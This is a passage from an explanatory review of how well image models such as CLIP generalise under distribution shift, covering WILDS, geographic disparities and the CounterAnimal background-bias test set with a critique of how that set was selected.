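where p_o is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If a person and a model are each right 60 percent of the time, chance alone makes them agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent of images. If they actually agree on 64 percent, κ is 0.25. The measured values stay below about 0.45, where 1 would mean identical errors.

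The researchers conclude that the best models have become more accurate than people without becoming more like them. The accuracy scores support the first claim for these distortions. The second claim requires knowing how much people agree with each other, which the experiment can't measure because only one person saw each image. Two people guessing at heavily distorted pictures might also disagree often.

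The results count against the idea that web-trained models only recognise what they have already seen, because scoring 50 to 80 percent on strange distortions, with 16 possible answers, requires some general ability. But every model in the comparison loses a lot of accuracy, and a loss of 42 points is as large as the one ObjectNet caused in ordinary networks from before 2019.

### Wildlife cameras, tissue slides and satellites

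Artificial distortions test a model's limits, but few developers will encounter them. WILDS, a collection that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues released in 2021, gathers shifts that occur when models are deployed. It includes three datasets discussed earlier: iWildCam (wildlife cameras), Camelyon17 (tissue slides) and FMoW (satellite images).

Zero-shot models do so poorly on all three kinds of image that the size of their accuracy gap is not very informative. CLIP scored below 30 percent on the wildlife and satellite tasks, and DataComp's models stayed close to chance on tumour tissue regardless of how their training data was filtered.

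More or better-filtered web data has not solved the tissue task, most likely because a general crawl contains few tissue patches with captions that state whether they show a tumour, and filtering cannot add more. Training on labelled images from the task helps much more, but models trained this way can reach 95 percent accuracy at the hospitals in their training data and still drop to chance at a new one.

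Li, Hong and colleagues caution that each dataset in collections like WILDS has a largely fixed degree of shift, such as the shift to one new hospital. Accuracy on MNIST fell suddenly between neighbouring noise levels, so a good score at one new hospital may not predict the score at another that uses a slightly stronger stain.

### Photographs from different parts of the world

A stove or a toothbrush can look different in Lagos and in Oslo, and the web has many more pictures from some places than from others. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) tests models on two large crowdsourced collections of photographs from around the world. As models improved on ImageNet, they gained 2.5 times as much accuracy on the standard shifted test sets as on these geographic ones. The best models also had regional disparities in accuracy nearly three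 times as large as those of weaker models.

The disparity between regions can grow even when accuracy rises in all of them. In a hypothetical case, a better model raises accuracy from 70 to 85 percent in one region and from 65 to 70 percent in another, so the disparity grows from 5 to 15 points. People in the second region get a much smaller improvement than they would expect from the model's ImageNet score.

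More curated or representative data is promising, according to the study. Size alone has done little so far, with even 100 billion image-text pairs lowering the error on household objects from different countries by less than 3 points. Quality filtering made results on cultural tasks worse. Making the data more representative would mean deliberately collecting more photographs from places the web covers poorly.

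### Animals in unusual places

The web also has misleading patterns of its own, such as polar bears that usually appear on snow. The standard shifted sets may miss them, because researchers designed them around the weaknesses of ImageNet models. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test set called CounterAnimal to look for CLIP's own misleading cues:

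1. Download the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each of a number of ImageNet's animals from iNaturalist, a site where people share sightings of wildlife.
2. Remove wrong labels, damaged images and photographs in which the animal is small or largely hidden.
3. Label the background of each photograph by hand, for example as snow, grass, water or sky.
4. Classify the photographs with a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, and keep the animals for which accuracy differs by more than 5 points between backgrounds.
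5. For each remaining animal, put the background with the highest accuracy in the "easy" group and the one with the lowest in the "hard" group.

The resulting dataset covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model used in step 4 recognises 97.6 percent of polar bears on snow and 70.9 percent on grass. Its accuracy on vultures falls from 87.8 percent against the sky to 41.8 percent in trees.

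The next table gives results for that model and several others. For the last column, a line through the two models trained on LAION-2B serves as the reference:

logit(hard accuracy) ≈ 1.04 · logit(easy accuracy) − 0.91.

| Model | Training data | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) | Hard accuracy above the line (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used for selection) | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 | −8.7 |
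| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 | −0.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 | 0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 80.4 | 64.2 | 16.1 | +0.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 85.0 | 70.6 | 14.4 | −0.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 | 0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 | +1.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 90.8 | 80.6 | 10.2 | −0.6 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 | +1.0 |
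| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 | +4.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 | +3.4 |

Every CLIP model loses accuracy on the hard photographs. Training on five times as much LAION data reduces the drop by only about one point. Better-filtered data reduces it by 4 to 7 points, and larger networks also reduce it more than extra data does. Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that larger networks and better filtering make CLIP less dependent on misleading backgrounds, and say this still holds when they measure effective robustness.

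The last column gives less support to the claim about filtering. The models trained on filtered data stay within 2 points of the line, so their accuracy drops about as much as that of an equally accurate model trained on unfiltered LAION data. DataComp's filters had a similar effect on the standard shifted sets.

### A test set chosen from CLIP's mistakes

All 15 ImageNet models in the study lie above the CLIP line, by 0.7 to 4.2 points. Wang, Lin and colleagues interpret this as evidence that ImageNet models are more robust to these backgrounds. But they chose the test's animals and backgrounds based on a CLIP model's errors, which puts CLIP models at a disadvantage, just as ImageNet-A disadvantages ResNets. The effect is clear in the model used for the selection, which drops 30.2 points, compared with 22 to 24 for the same architecture trained on three other datasets.

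Wang, Lin and colleagues defend choosing the photographs by CLIP's errors. They wanted to find what CLIP has learned wrongly, and the drop also appears in CLIP models that weren't used in the selection. This is a good answer to the charge that they only found the quirks of one network, but it doesn't make the comparison with ImageNet models fair. If they had chosen the photographs by a ResNet-50's errors instead, the ranking of CLIP and ImageNet models might well be reversed.

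Chance may also have inflated the drop. With about 160 easy and 130 hard photographs per animal, accuracy on two backgrounds can differ by 5 points through sampling error alone, and step 5 picks the most extreme pair. Other models are then tested on the same photographs, so if the hard group happens to include more blurred or distant animals, it will be harder for all of them, whatever the background.

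Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested how much of this drop the background causes. They used a segmentation model to outline the animal, painted everything else grey and cropped the picture to the outline. The drop for a CLIP ViT-L/14 shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5, which suggests that the background causes only part of it. In a second test, they gave the outline to AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that accepts a mask as an extra input, and the drop only shrank from 17.0 points to 15.2. The first test is more informative, because AlphaCLIP still receives the background.

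On the first test's figures, the background explains just over 40 percent of the drop. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the hard photographs may simply be harder to classify. One weakness is that they picked the outline that made the correct label most probable, which nobody could do in practice. But choosing without the label gave almost the same drop, 8.8 points.

### How strong is the reliance on backgrounds?

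Other evidence confirms that backgrounds affect CLIP's accuracy, though the size of the effect remains uncertain. Waterbirds places the same birds on different backgrounds, which avoids the problem of some photographs being harder than others. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3 percent of waterbirds on water and 70.1 percent on land, compared with 99.1 percent of landbirds on land and 90.5 percent on water. The paper also reports that its modified model was less sensitive to the background after training on only 12 million image-text pairs, so this weakness doesn't depend on data size alone.

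Wang, Lin and colleagues also offer a theory. Like Xue and colleagues, they study linear encoders with one reliable feature, the animal, and one misleading feature, the background. They prove that contrastive training produces large errors on images with misleading backgrounds when the background signal is strong enough and nearly always matches the class in training. When the animal feature has an average size and a variance of 1, the result requires a background signal at least 1.5 times as strong, and the model then misclassifies about half or more of the mismatched images.

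The proof by Xue and colleagues rests on different assumptions, so this only seems to contradict it. The earlier example of their theory used two equally strong signals. Real photographs probably vary in which case they resemble. Snow may fill most of a picture of a polar bear, while a close-up of a beetle shows little besides the beetle.

To test the theory, Wang, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on images in which each of nine kinds of object usually appeared against its own background colour. Fine-tuning with the contrastive loss had no real advantage over ordinary fine-tuning, even when the captions named the colour.

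More recent findings are mixed. *From What to How* (2025) finds that CLIP resists misleading visual cues better than linear classifiers do, and that larger CLIP models do so better than smaller ones. It also finds that CLIP is much worse than those classifiers when a class name has two meanings, such as "crane", or when the picture contains misleading text. *SwordBench* (2026) still uses CounterAnimal and describes it as showing that CLIP relies partly on the background.

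A fairer test would choose its images without using any model's errors. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) comes closer to this by generating the same set of backgrounds, from desert to indoor scenes, for each of 33 ImageNet classes. Every object, such as a camel, therefore appears in snow as well as on sand. However, generated scenes also differ from real photographs, so a drop in accuracy on them would still need to be checked against real photographs of animals in unusual places.
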